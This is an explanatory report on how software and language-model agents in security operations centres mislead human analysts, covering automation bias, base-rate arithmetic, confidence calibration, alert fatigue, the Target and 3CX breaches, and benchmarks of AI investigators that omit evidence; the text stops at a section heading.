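# How automated recommendations can mislead human analysts in cyber defence

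## What advice do security analysts get from software, and how do they use it?

A security operations centre (SOC) is the in-house or outsourced team that watches an organisation's networks and computers for attacks and responds to them. The team works from telemetry, the logs and measurements that computers and networks record about their own activity. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites practitioner reports of large companies that take in tens to hundreds of billions of events a day. This is far too much for people to read, so software goes through the telemetry first. A detection tool raises an alert when an event may be part of an attack, and other software ranks, labels or summarises the alerts, or proposes a response. Software that does any of this for a person who then decides what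 to do is called a decision support system.

The software's advice can be wrong in two ways. A false alarm labels something harmless as malicious, which wastes an analyst's time and sometimes locks an employee out or takes a server offline. The software can also give a false assurance, labelling something malicious as harmless, which can leave an attacker inside the network after the case is closed.

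### One login, from log record to decision

In an invented but typical case, an accountant's account shows a login from Hamburg at 09:02 and another from São Paulo at 09:40. The cities are about 10,000 km apart, so the accountant would have had to travel at roughly 16,000 km/h to make both logins. SOC staff call this an "impossible traveler". The cause could be a stolen password, or the accountant could have switched on a VPN, a service that routes traffic through a computer elsewhere and makes the login seem to come from there.

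The case starts as two log records, each with a time, an account, a network address and a note that the login succeeded. No analyst looks at them yet. If the login service does not record a detail or pass it on, the SOC cannot see it.

The records flow into a SIEM (security information and event management system), the central store where the SOC searches its logs and runs its detection rules. One rule compares each login with the account's previous one and raises an alert only if the travel speed between the two locations would have to exceed a set limit. An attacker who used the same stolen password from an address in Hamburg would stay below that limit, so the analyst would get no advice about the login.

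The alert contains only the name of the rule, the account, the two places and times, and a severity level that someone chose when writing the rule. Records of what the account did after logging in are usually kept elsewhere.

A filter may remove the alert before it reaches anyone. Ndichu and colleagues describe a filter as a function that takes an alert's features and returns "pass" or "suppress", with the aim of removing alerts that are very probably benign. If the SOC suppresses impossible-traveler alerts from the addresses of a popular VPN provider, the filter may remove the accountant's alert whether the accountant or an attacker logged in. Overloaded analysts also write their own blanket suppression rules, which leave gaps that a careful attacker can use.

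Alerts that pass the filter go into a ranked queue. Ranking removes no alerts, but if the queue holds 300 and the shift gets through only the first 120, the alert ranked 210th goes unseen, just as if the filter had removed it. Ndichu and colleagues define the uninvestigated rate as the share of alerts on which nobody makes a decision.

Suppose the accountant's alert is in place 35, so an analyst opens it. Beside it is a verdict, the label that a system gives an event: "likely benign, 92%". Below the verdict is a summary written by a language model, a program like ChatGPT that produces text in response to text. The summary contains two true statements, that the user has logged in from Brazil before and that the address belongs to a commercial VPN. The model was also given forty other log records from the same hour, and one of them shows that the account has just started forwarding its mail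 to an outside address. If the model left that record out, the analyst can't tell from the summary that anything is missing. The last line is a proposed response: close the alert.

Analysts first triage an alert, deciding whether to close it or escalate it for investigation. In many SOCs, the most junior staff, Tier 1, do this. Tier 2 investigates the alerts they escalate, and Tier 3 does forensics and looks for attackers that no alert has revealed.

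*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes fourteen months in a university SOC, where two of the researchers worked shifts as Tier 1 analysts. For a typical alert about an outside address, an analyst first looks the address up in threat intelligence, meaning reports and data about attackers, their tools and their methods. The analyst then searches the SIEM for the internal machine that communicated with it, uses another tool to find which device held that internal address at the time, and finds the device's owner in yet another. Each system has its own login and query format. Analysts spend much of a shift copying values between browser tabs and only a small fraction of it making judgements. A ready-made answer is appealing because it spares them these lookups, but checking it fully can mean doing most of them anyway.

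### Six kinds of advice

Security software gives analysts rankings and verdicts. A verdict is a claim about what an event is, and later investigation can prove it wrong. A bad ranking is harder to catch because a ranking only puts one alert ahead of another and is never flatly false.

A confidence score is an estimate of how likely a tool's verdict is to be right. It is useful only if it is well calibrated, meaning that the stated confidence matches how often the verdicts prove right. About 92 in 100 verdicts marked 92% should be correct. Tilbury and Flowerday (2024), who reviewed 48 articles on SOC automation selected from 599, want tools to disclose their confidence in each recommendation and, separately, their reliability over time. The two are easy to confuse, but a tool with an excellent record can still be close to guessing about the current alert.

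An explanation gives reasons. *Humans and Automation*, a companion review by Tilbury and Flowerday, distinguishes interpretability from explainability. Interpretability concerns whether the analyst can work out from the alert how the intrusion unfolded. Explainability concerns how the tool works and why it reached its result. A summary may contain no verdict, but it determines which facts the analyst will have in mind.

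A recommended action is the most consequential kind of advice, because the action can itself cause harm. SOC staff disagree about how serious that harm is. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations, all with some experience of language models. One analyst thought delay was a bigger risk than locking an account by mistake, since an administrator can unlock it the next day. Another considered automated actions too risky.

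### Rules, classifiers, assistants and agents

The oldest source of advice is the fixed rule, such as the speed limit on logins. A person writes it, anyone can read why it fired, and the same input always gives the same output. Practitioners still value that predictability for raising alerts. "You cannot roll the dice when generating alarms," one told Thurner and colleagues. But a rule covers only the cases its author thought of.

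A trained classifier learns its criteria from examples, often alerts that analysts have already labelled. It returns a label and usually a score. It can combine many weak signs that nobody would have put into a rule, but it also learns the mistakes in the old labels, and its output is harder to explain than a rule's.

A language-model assistant answers in prose, either in a chat window or inside a security product. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to one such assistant over ten months. The analysts mostly used it to interpret what they were looking at and to build context, and made the high-stakes decisions themselves. Such a model lacks information about the particular organisation. One SOC manager told Thurner and colleagues about a model that kept flagging the nightly backups. Large encrypted transfers at night look like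 data theft if the model doesn't have the backup schedule.

An agent is a language model that also runs its own queries. The one that Banstola and colleagues built takes a ticket number, then alternates between identifying what information is missing and calling a tool to fetch it, until it can draft a report. It can call only a fixed set of read-only functions, so it cannot lock an account or delete anything. A failed run therefore doesn't damage the systems, but an analyst may still accept a wrong report. The researchers leave out this risk when they conclude that a failed run only wastes an investigation. An agent also chooses which evidence to fetch, so its report can omit a log it never opened as well as one it read but didn't include.

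In more than 90% of cases, analysts at that university reused the agent's output in the report that closed the ticket. Banstola and colleagues attribute this largely to how easily analysts could verify the output. The agent laid out its evidence as a manual report would, and a later version added screenshots of the pages it had looked up. The figure covers only experienced volunteers at one site and does not measure how often the reports were right.

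### How common language models are in SOCs

Few of the many adoption figures are about language models in particular. The largest survey not run by a vendor is the yearly one by the SANS Institute, a security training company, which had 444 respondents in 2026. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports that 79% of them use AI or machine-learning tools, 36% as part of a defined workflow and 43% outside one. The question counts language models together with the classifiers that SOCs have run for years, so 79% is best read as an upper limit on language-model use.

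Vendor figures are more specific but less reliable. Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) reports that 77% of security stacks contain generative AI, the category that includes language models. The company concedes that some respondents may be confusing one type of AI with another, and a tool can be in the stack without analysts reading its verdicts. An article that a vendor contributed to The Hacker News (2026) cites a survey of roughly 200 SOCs in which use of off-the-shelf language models grew 55% in one year, AI co-pilots 145% and agents 118%. Without the starting levels, these rates show that use is growing but not how common it is. Overall, most SOCs now use some kind of AI, and a large share probably use language models, but only about a third of the SANS respondents have given AI a defined role in the work.

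The practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed were happiest using language models for incident reports and summaries of threat intelligence. Most rejected them for core decisions such as detection and incident analysis. But the security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees said it had already deployed a language-model application that triages impossible-traveler alerts.

### Automation bias and its opposite

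Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice without enough checking, even when other available evidence contradicts it. The research began in aviation, where a 1998 paper by Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and two colleagues on automation bias in high-tech cockpits remains a standard reference. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares the design philosophies of Airbus and Boeing and finds that interfaces contribute to the bias even among highly trained pilots. Tilbury and Flowerday's 2024 review, *Automation Bias and Complacency in Security Operation Centers*, applies the idea to analysts who rely on a tool and stop looking for information that would confirm or contradict its output.

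Researchers distinguish errors of omission from errors of commission. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the aid did not flag it. For example, a filter suppresses an alert about an accountant's account, and the analyst never looks at the account, even though the accountant has just complained to the help desk about strange emails. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice. An analyst might lock the account because the tool recommends it, even though a calendar entry in plain view explains the VPN use.

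False assurances are hard to classify as errors of either commission or omission. If the tool recommends closing an alert about a real attack and the analyst closes it, the analyst has followed wrong advice, which is an error of commission, but the result is a missed attack, as in an error of omission. A fluent explanation of why a login is harmless also gives the analyst a reason to stop looking, unlike a cockpit warning light that stays off, which gives the pilot no information.

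The opposite failure is disuse, which means ignoring good advice. For example, an analyst who has closed forty harmless impossible-traveler alerts in a row might close the forty-first without reading it. *Humans and Automation* treats both failures as the wrong level of trust, since analysts should rely on tools that perform well and be wary of inconsistent ones. This assumes that analysts want to work with the tool. Tilbury and Flowerday (2025), in *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers*, surveyed 720 analysts and found that they preferred tasks to be done entirely by people or entirely by machines, with little interest in anything in between. Most of the practitioners whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed preferred assistance to full automation, but there were only 25 of them, recruited for their experience with language models. If the larger survey is right, analysts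 least like the usual arrangement, in which software advises and a person confirms.

### Counting the errors

Whether an analyst should trust a verdict depends partly on how often such verdicts are wrong, which can be measured in several ways. In a hypothetical example, a classifier labels 1,000 login alerts, and a thorough investigation later establishes the truth about each one.

| | Really malicious | Really harmless | Total |
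|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled malicious | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| Labelled benign | 5 | 935 | 940 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

In this example of 1,000 events, the classifier produces 45 false alarms (harmless events labelled malicious) and 5 false assurances (malicious events labelled harmless). The base rate, the share of all events that are malicious, is 20 in 1,000, or 2%. Precision, the share of events labelled malicious that really are, is 15 of 60, or 25%. Recall, the share of malicious events that the classifier labels malicious, is 15 of 20, or 75%. The false-positive rate, the share of harmless events labelled malicious, is 45 of 980, or about 4.6%. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise a false-positive rate under 5% even though three out of four events the tool labels malicious are harmless.

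In a working SOC, benign labels are the hardest to check. Analysts discover false alarms because they investigate them, but they rarely reopen closed alerts, so an attack wrongly labelled benign tends to surface only when the attacker does visible damage. A SOC may therefore know its precision fairly well but have little idea of its recall.

Changing the threshold at which the classifier labels an event malicious generally reduces either false alarms or missed attacks and increases the other, and there is no agreement on which error to prefer. Tilbury and Flowerday want tools to compete on low false-positive rates because analysts already have too many alerts, although they add that SOCs cannot tolerate false negatives. A majority of the practitioners in Thurner and colleagues' study wanted language models to err towards false alarms and leave the final check to people. They had come to worry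 more about attacks that a trusted model misses. The choice is harder when attacks are rarer than in the table. In one large SOC that Ndichu and colleagues cite, only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack.

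## Why can an accurate detector still mislead?

When attacks are rare, a detector can label 99% of events correctly and still be wrong almost every time it labels one malicious. With enough harmless events, even a small error rate produces far more false alarms than there are attacks to find. People often miss this because they look at a test's error rate and forget how rarely the thing it tests for occurs, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

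*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies the idea to computer security. It first considers a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000. If 10,000 people take the test, the one sick person will probably test positive, but so will about 100 healthy people. A patient who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

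### One million alerts

Suppose a classifier examines 1,000,000 alerts, 100 of which come from real attacks. With 95% recall, it labels 95 of those 100 malicious. With a 1% false-positive rate, it also labels 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless alerts malicious.

| | Really an attack | Really harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled malicious | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| Labelled benign | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
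| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 malicious verdicts are right, a precision of 0.94%, or about 1 in 106. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause once the evidence is in, produces the same figure from the rates alone:

P(attack | malicious verdict) = P(attack) × recall / [P(attack) × recall + P(harmless) × false-positive rate]

= 0.0001 × 0.95 / [0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.9999 × 0.01] ≈ 0.0094

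Better recall would hardly improve precision, which would rise only to 0.99% even if the classifier caught all 100 attacks. Precision would rise to 8.7% if the classifier mislabelled a tenth as many harmless alerts. For half of its "malicious" verdicts to be right, it could mislabel only about one harmless alert in 10,500.

Axelsson reached the same conclusion for a small computer installation with two intrusions among 100,000 events a day. If a detector caught every intrusion and had a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, two thirds of its alarms would be genuine. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be. Several detectors tested by then had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times higher than the 1 in 100,000 that Axelsson thought necessary. Axelsson acknowledges that the intrusion frequencies are assumptions, but the argument depends only on attacks being very rare.

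A malicious verdict still raises the chance of an attack from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 106. It multiplies the odds of an attack by 95, which is the detector's recall divided by its false-positive rate. This factor is called the likelihood ratio. If a second detector of the same quality also flags the alert, and its mistakes are independent of the first detector's, the odds are multiplied by 95 again and the chance of an attack reaches about 47%. A second detector that makes the same mistakes as the first would add much less.

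When attacks are this rare, a benign verdict is nearly always right, however poor the detector, which Axelsson calls the base-rate fallacy in reverse. The classifier makes only 5 errors in 989,906 benign verdicts, but a program that labelled every alert benign would be right 99.99% of the time and detect no attacks. The classifier's overall accuracy is lower, at 99.0%.

### How rare attacks are in a real SOC

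The example's base rate of 0.01% is the share that Ndichu and colleagues cite for one large SOC. The figure comes from *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which analysed alerts from the SOC of a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois. The centre's network monitor raised 14,429,534 alerts between December 2020 and July 2022, and the researchers could tie 1,114 of them to successful attacks. That is 0.008%, which they round to 0.01%.

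Those 1,114 alerts came from three attacks, with 1,101 from one of them. In November 2021 an attacker got into a database server through an account that had no password. The break-in raised no alert. The alerts began two minutes later, when the attacker used the server to scan other machines, and an analyst cut the server off about three and a half hours after that. About 6% of that day's alerts came from the attack. Almost every other day in the period had no alerts from attacks, so an analyst who estimated the base rate from an ordinary month would have put it at zero.

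The figure also depends on what counts as an attack. At least 27% of the alerts came from attempts that failed, mostly automated scans of the network. These were malicious, so a classifier that flags them is correct, but the SOC had little reason to investigate them. Another 49% were "benign triggers", where a rule fires as written but the activity has a legitimate explanation, such as a security test that the SOC had ordered. The researchers could not explain the remaining 24%, which may include attacks that nobody noticed.

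This evidence comes only from network alerts at one SOC, whose network is unusually open because outside scientists use it. Companies with closed networks may see a different mix of alerts. The worked example also leaves out attacks that raise no alert. Of eleven successful attacks between 2018 and 2022, four raised no relevant network alert, and the SOC learned of them from users or other sources.

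### What analysts learn from the verdicts

An analyst who works through the malicious verdicts in the example has a 39% chance of finding no attack among the first hundred, and would naturally learn to distrust the tool. Axelsson predicted that low precision would "teach" a security officer to ignore every alarm, even if there were few enough to investigate them all. In 2000 no one had tested this in computer security, so the prediction rested on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. Axelsson concluded from them that most operators lose faith in a device well before half of its alarms are false. Axelsson also cites a 1948 source for the advice to burgle an alarmed building during normal working hours, when guards are used to false alarms.

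An analyst who rechecks the tool's benign verdicts is likely to conclude that they are reliable. After 1,000 rechecks, the chance of having found no errors is 99.5%, and most people would stop checking long before that. But this clean record is almost no evidence that the tool is good. If the tool cleared every alert, including all the attacks, 1,000 random rechecks would still find no errors about 90% of the time, so a random sample of cleared alerts has to be very large to reveal a bad detector.

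So the analyst learns to distrust the tool's alarms and trust its all-clears. Experience does not correct these habits because both are right on average. But they lead the analyst to doubt the alarms for the 95 attacks the tool caught and to leave the 5 it missed unchecked.

### When an unlikely attack is worth investigating

An alarm that is probably false may still deserve an investigation, because a missed attack usually costs more than a wasted half hour. Let p be the probability that an alert is a real attack, C_FP the cost of escalating a harmless alert and C_FN the cost of closing a real one. Escalating has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, since the effort is wasted only if the alert is harmless. Closing has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Escalating is the cheaper choice, or at least no dearer, when

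p × C_FN ≥ (1 − p) × C_FP, which rearranges to p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or about 0.091. Analysts should then escalate an alert with a 10% chance of being an attack, although it is probably harmless. But each malicious verdict in the example has only a 0.94% chance of being right, so at this ratio the SOC would do better to ignore the classifier. Missing all 100 attacks would be as bad as 1,000 false alarms, whereas investigating every malicious verdict would produce 9,999 false alarms and still miss 5 attacks. Escalating these verdicts is worthwhile only if a miss is more than about 105 times as bad as a false alarm (9,999 divided by 95).

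The ratio of real costs may well be higher than that. If an analyst paid $50 an hour takes half an hour to investigate an alert, a false alarm costs $25. Investigating the malicious verdicts then saves money if a missed attack costs more than about $2,600, while rechecking the benign verdicts saves money only if it costs more than about $4.9 million. Ndichu and colleagues quote an IBM estimate that the average data breach cost $4.88 million in 2024, but many missed attacks never become a breach of that size.

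The rule works only if p is a calibrated probability and the SOC has time for every worthwhile investigation. Investigating the 10,094 malicious verdicts would take one person about two and a half years of full-time work. When staff are short, a false alarm does more harm because it takes an analyst away from investigating a real attack.

### A simulation of misleading confidence scores

Many tools show a confidence score without relating it to the harm a missed attack or a false alarm would cause, and an analyst may reasonably assume that a score of 0.3 means the alert is safe to close. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, simulated the possible damage. They trained two common classifiers, a logistic regression and a random forest, on a public dataset of network traffic and treated each test record as an alert. They applied three rules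 for when an analyst escalates, and counted each missed attack as ten times as harmful as a false alarm.

The baseline analyst sees only a label and escalates when the classifier's score is at least 0.5. The analyst with the mismatched display sees the raw score and escalates when it is at least 0.7. The analyst with the aligned display sees a calibrated probability and escalates when it is at least 0.091.

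| Classifier | Analyst's rule | Missed attacks | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Baseline (0.5) | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| Logistic regression | Mismatched (0.7) | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| Logistic regression | Aligned (0.091) | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest | Baseline (0.5) | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| Random forest | Mismatched (0.7) | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
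| Random forest | Aligned (0.091) | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

Chowdhury and Tanvir simulated analysts using assumed decision rules and have only planned a study with 40 participants. The simulation therefore shows what would happen if people escalated only at 0.7, but not whether a displayed score makes real people behave that way. They say that the mismatched display substantially increases missed attacks, yet with the random forest, misses rose by only 109 and the total cost fell slightly. Their aligned rule also includes a safeguard that escalates alerts with a probability between 0.45 and 0.55, but this had no effect because the rule already escalates everything above 0.091.

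The large gain from the aligned rule is more convincing, but the test data include at least 32,490 attacks. Yang and colleagues warn that public benchmarks usually contain a far larger share of attacks than a real SOC sees. That share affects calibration as well as cost. In the million-alert example, a malicious verdict from the classifier is right 0.94% of the time, but if half the alerts were attacks, it would be right 99% of the time. A vendor could therefore calibrate a score honestly on attack-rich data and still produce scores that are far too high in a customer's network.

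### Alert fatigue

Even a well-rested analyst with perfect judgement would face the base-rate problem, and facing it every day leads to alert fatigue. Ndichu and colleagues define a SOC as having alert fatigue when at least one of three measures exceeds what it can tolerate: the uninvestigated rate, the false-positive rate, or the fall in an analyst's accuracy since the start of the shift.

The best-known account of analysts' experience with false alarms is *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), which surveyed 20 SOC practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven SOCs. The title comes from a lead analyst who estimated that 99% of the SOC's alarms were false positives, "but we still have to look at them." That was one person's impression, and experiences varied widely. One survey respondent found 1 real threat in every 100 alerts investigated, while another found 50 in 200.

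In the survey, 14 of the 20 respondents agreed that their tools often produce false positives and 2 disagreed. Only 5 agreed that the tools often miss attacks, while 6 disagreed and 9 were neutral. These answers are consistent with analysts seeing false alarms all day and rarely learning about missed attacks, but the sample is too small to prove it.

The interviewees attributed most of their "false positives" to benign triggers. Others came from crude rules. One provider had a customer that sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command that deletes data, so every sale set off a database attack alarm. The provider couldn't switch the rule off, because it might also catch a real attack. Fixing such alarms takes knowledge of the customer's business, which general improvements to a detector would not provide.

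Analysts told Alahmadi and colleagues that they lost respect for alarms that came with no usable reason. They had more respect for rules that combine evidence from several sources, which makes sense because independent detectors are less likely to raise a false alarm together than alone. An engineer at a company that monitors other firms' networks said most analysts were afraid not to report something, so they passed a great many alarms on to customers. This protects the analyst from blame for a missed attack but leaves the customer to deal with the false alarms. These accounts are self-reports, mainly from security companies in Europe, and they cannot show how often a tired analyst dismisses a real attack.

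In a newer field study, *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed twelve SOC employees real alarms from their own workplace and asked whether each one pointed to a genuine security problem. The employees were right 83% of the time but could hardly ever justify their answers correctly. One possible reason is that people who know an alarm type is usually harmless can be right about most cases without examining the evidence. They would then miss the rare real alarm that looks like all the others.

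### Target, 2013

In November 2013, attackers used a refrigeration contractor's stolen login to enter the network of the American retailer Target and put card-stealing malware on its tills. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) uses press reports and outside analyses to reconstruct what happened next. On 30 November the attackers installed a second kind of malware to carry the stolen data out of the network, and they updated it on the night of 2 December. Target's detection system, made by FireEye, raised urgent alerts both times. Antivirus software had already flagged the same server around 28 November.

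The attackers began moving data out of Target's network on 2 December, so the security team had about two days after the first FireEye alert to prevent the theft. The team did not act, and Target learned of the breach from the US Department of Justice on 12 December. The attackers took details of 40 million payment cards and personal information on up to 70 million customers.

The alert carried only the generic name "malware.binary". The committee's staff suggest that employees may have taken it for a false positive if the system often raised alarms, which is plausible but a guess. Alahmadi and colleagues, who also draw on press coverage, add that Target's SOC in Bangalore noticed the alert and escalated it to Minneapolis, where nobody acted. If so, the first triage decision was correct and the failure came after escalation, whereas the cost rule assumes that an escalated attack gets stopped.

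FireEye's system could also have deleted the malware automatically, but Target had switched that function off. *Target ignored its own warning system* (2014), a post on DataBreaches.net, quotes a Reuters report in which experts said that the vast majority of FireEye's customers did the same. The system was known for flagging harmless data, and a wrong deletion could halt a company's email and web traffic. On this account, the risk of false alarms had already led Target to turn off a defence that did not depend on anyone reading an alert. The post also mentions a break-in at another retailer, Neiman Marcus, where staff reportedly ignored almost 60,000 alarms that they took for false positives.

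### 3CX, 2023

In the 3CX case, the people who dismissed the warning checked it first. 3CX makes software for phone calls over the internet and had more than 600,000 business customers. Attackers planted malicious code in its desktop app, which the company then distributed as an ordinary update. This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through a supplier they trust. NCSC Ireland's *3CX Supply Chain Compromise*, a government advisory, describes malware that collected both data and saved passwords from users' browsers.

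The security company SentinelOne saw a spike in detections of 3CX's app from 22 March 2023, and its product blocked the installers (SentinelOne, 2023). The detections were based on the program's behaviour, so they did not depend on recognising a known malicious file. On the same day, a 3CX customer asked on the company's forum whether other security products were also raising alerts. *3CX knew its app was flagged as malicious but took no action* (Goodin, 2023) reports that users in the discussion decided it was a false positive and made exceptions for the app. The warnings were correct, so these exceptions meant that a malicious app would continue to be treated as safe.

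Vumetric's *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive* (2023) reproduces an email to The Register in which 3CX's chief executive, Nick Galea, later explained the company's reasoning. 3CX had run the app through VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs, and the service found no threat. The company concluded that SentinelOne's alert was a false positive, which Galea said was "not unusual for VoIP apps" (apps for internet calls). It checked again a few days later and got the same result. In CyberScoop's *‘They outsmarted us.’ 3CX CEO acknowledges mistakes handling potential supply chain cyberattack*, Galea also said that the company had not reacted at once because it received so many similar warnings. It grasped the extent of the breach only when another security company, CrowdStrike, supplied full details. ITPro's *3CX CEO suggests state-sponsored hackers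 behind supply chain malware attack* describes a forum post in which Galea dated the first report to the evening of 29 March. That date is hard to reconcile with the customer warnings a week earlier and the company's own two checks.

Galea was probably right that most alerts about such apps are false, and a compromise of the supplier's own installer is rare. But Galea gave the all-clear too much weight. Antivirus programs often fail to recognise new malware, so a clean result was likely whether or not the app was infected. If they pass 99% of harmless apps and 90% of newly infected ones (invented figures), a clean result reduces the odds of an infection by only about 9%. Repeating the check a few days later adds little, because the same programs are likely to miss the same file.

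Missing a real attack was also far more harmful than investigating a false alarm. A closer look at the app would have taken 3CX's engineers some hours or days, while a miss exposed hundreds of thousands of organisations. Given that difference, an alert was worth investigating even if the chance of a real attack was far below 1%, so one that was very probably false still deserved more than a scan. Customers were also dealing with unrelated false alerts that week. Euro Security's *Backdoor in 3CX VoIP software* includes a comment by Johannes Ullrich of the SANS Institute that Microsoft's Defender had wrongly flagged many links to Zoom meetings as malicious and flooded security teams with alerts, possibly leading them to ignore valid warnings from the same tool.

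## What do AI investigators get wrong when nobody is attacking them?

An AI investigator is a language-model agent that searches the logs itself. Because it chooses its own evidence, it can mislead an analyst even when it reads every record correctly.

### From a lead to a report

An investigation begins with a lead, usually an alert. The agent queries the logs, reads the records, and picks out an address, account or process number to use in the next query. When it stops, it writes a report that cites the records behind each claim.

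AI investigators can miss an attack when they cannot search the logs. In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026) gave four small language models an alert that said only "Suspicious behaviour", plus a statistical overview of the surrounding network alerts. The logs came from a real attack exercise and included 286 failed logins to one account. Without querying the logs, the models never answered "malicious" in 400 runs; they answered "uncertain" in 264 and "benign" in 136. When they could query the logs, they answered "malicious" in 370 of 400 runs. However, the test covered only one fairly blatant attack, and one of the models, GPT-5-mini, also answered "uncertain" in all 100 runs on a harmless period, which is safe but does not reduce analysts' work.

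*APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents reconstruct multi-step attacks by skilled intruders. In a longer investigation, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra examined a reconstruction of a 2019 intrusion by the hacking group APT27. It received three leads, two of them harmless, and was not told which. One lead concerned a request to a web server. The agent traced the sender's address to a later request for an odd page, then searched the server's own records and found which program had created that page. It used process numbers to find other programs the attacker had started. One had opened an outside connection, which the agent matched to an encrypted session in the network logs.

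The agent retrieved 152 different records in 22 operations. These contained enough evidence for all 13 of the attacker's actions, but its report cited enough for only ten. For one of the other three, it cited a program's start but not its end, which the scoring rule also required. An analyst could probably have filled that gap, but other runs left out far more.

### Three places to lose evidence

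Suppose the accountant's login from São Paulo really was an attack, and the attacker took ten actions, from the first login to a forged invoice. The numbers below are invented.

| Stage | Actions remaining | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker acts | 10 | |
| The logs contain enough evidence | 8 | 80% (availability) |
| The agent's queries return enough evidence | 6 | 75% (acquisition) |
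| The report cites enough evidence | 3 | 50% (retention) |

The report documents 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.50 = 30% of the attack. Wang and colleagues' main score, citation coverage, leaves out actions that the logs cannot establish, since no agent could find evidence for them. Here that score would be 3 out of 8, or 37.5%.

Each loss needs a different fix. The SOC would have to collect more logs to recover the first two missing actions, search better to recover the next two, and only improve the report to recover the last three. An analyst reading the report can't tell these losses apart, because it omits all seven actions. If the mail-forwarding rule is among them, the analyst may reset the password and close the case while the attacker continues to read the accountant's mail.

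In this benchmark, a set of records is "enough evidence" only if it proves the action, and any set that does so counts. For example, one record may show that process 4120 created a file, and another that process 4120 was the web server. Neither record alone shows that the web server created the file. With full logs, 70.1% of the actions that the logs can establish need at least two records.

### What eleven models found

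To build the benchmark, Wang and colleagues screened 6,217 reports on real intrusions and reconstructed 56 attacks. Software then generated 16.4 million log records, fewer than 0.07% of which belong to the attacks. Each attack appears under up to seven logging conditions, giving 370 cases in total. The shares below are for the ten attacks in the main experiments.

| Condition | What the agent can search | Actions the logs can establish |
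|---|---|---|
| Full | All records | 97.3% |
| Endpoint only | Records made by the computers themselves | 85.3% |
| Network only | Records of traffic between computers | 37.3% |
| Short retention | 4 to 8 hours of history, depending on the log | 65.3% |
| Sampling | About half of the network events are missing | 94.7% |
| Targeted deletion | The evidence for one action is missing, as if an intruder had erased it | 85.3% |
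| Harmless deletion | An equal number of harmless records is missing | 97.3% |

Across these conditions, eleven models found enough evidence for an average of 44.3% of the recoverable actions (those the logs could establish) and cited enough for 25.0%. Some weak models lowered these averages. MiniMax-M2, for example, found enough evidence for 18.3% and cited enough for 4.3%, while the best model, GPT-6 Astra, reached 75.5% and 48.2%.

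Even the best model, GPT-6 Astra, documented less than half of the attackers' actions that the logs could show. Counting each action once per case, the attackers took 340 actions. The logs could not establish 62 of them, which left 278. GPT-6 Astra documented 134 of these and never found enough evidence for another 68. It found evidence for the remaining 76 but did not cite it properly, and for most of these the report cited none of the relevant records. The model had room to write more, since it typically used about 9,800 of the 50,000 tokens (word fragments) allowed.

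None of the records that GPT-6 Astra cited was background activity, so an analyst could have been fairly confident that its citations pointed to the attack, but not that they covered all of it. The software around the model also matters. When both ran MiniMax-M3, one agent framework kept 69% of the actions it had found evidence for, and another kept 89% but had found evidence for fewer actions.

Every case in the benchmark contains an attack, so the scores cannot show how often an agent would report an attack when there was none. They also don't show when a sentence is wrong even though its citation is relevant. For example, one report described connections at ten-minute intervals but cited two that were almost 75 minutes apart.

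### Similar scores, different findings

To see what happens when a SOC has fewer logs, Wang and colleagues compared reports that eleven models wrote with full logs and with endpoint logs only. They used 41 actions that could be established from either set of logs, which gave the models 451 chances to document an action.

The reports documented 124 of the 451 with full logs and 117 with endpoint logs, a fall of just 1.6 percentage points. But only 80 were documented in both cases. The other 44 of the original 124 (35.5%) were missing from the endpoint-log reports, which documented 37 new ones. A SOC that looked only at the overall score would conclude that it could drop its network logs and lose almost nothing, although the new reports describe a noticeably different part of each attack.

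In 32 of the 44 losses, the agent's queries no longer returned enough evidence. In the other 12, the queries returned enough evidence, but the agent did not cite it in its report. Sometimes the agent failed to adapt. In one run with only endpoint logs, it queried a missing web log and never found the endpoint records that would have answered the question, although a run with full logs had found them.

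The missing logs do not explain all of the 35.5%. The comparison uses one run per model and condition, and language models' results vary from run to run. The harmless-deletion condition, which used a slightly different set of attacks, gives a rough estimate of this variation. In that condition, 21 of 81 documented actions (26%) lost their support even though the evidence needed to prove them was still available. A good part of the 35.5% may therefore be ordinary inconsistency. This is hardly better for analysts, who usually see one report and cannot know what a second run would have found.

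### Why an empty search proves little

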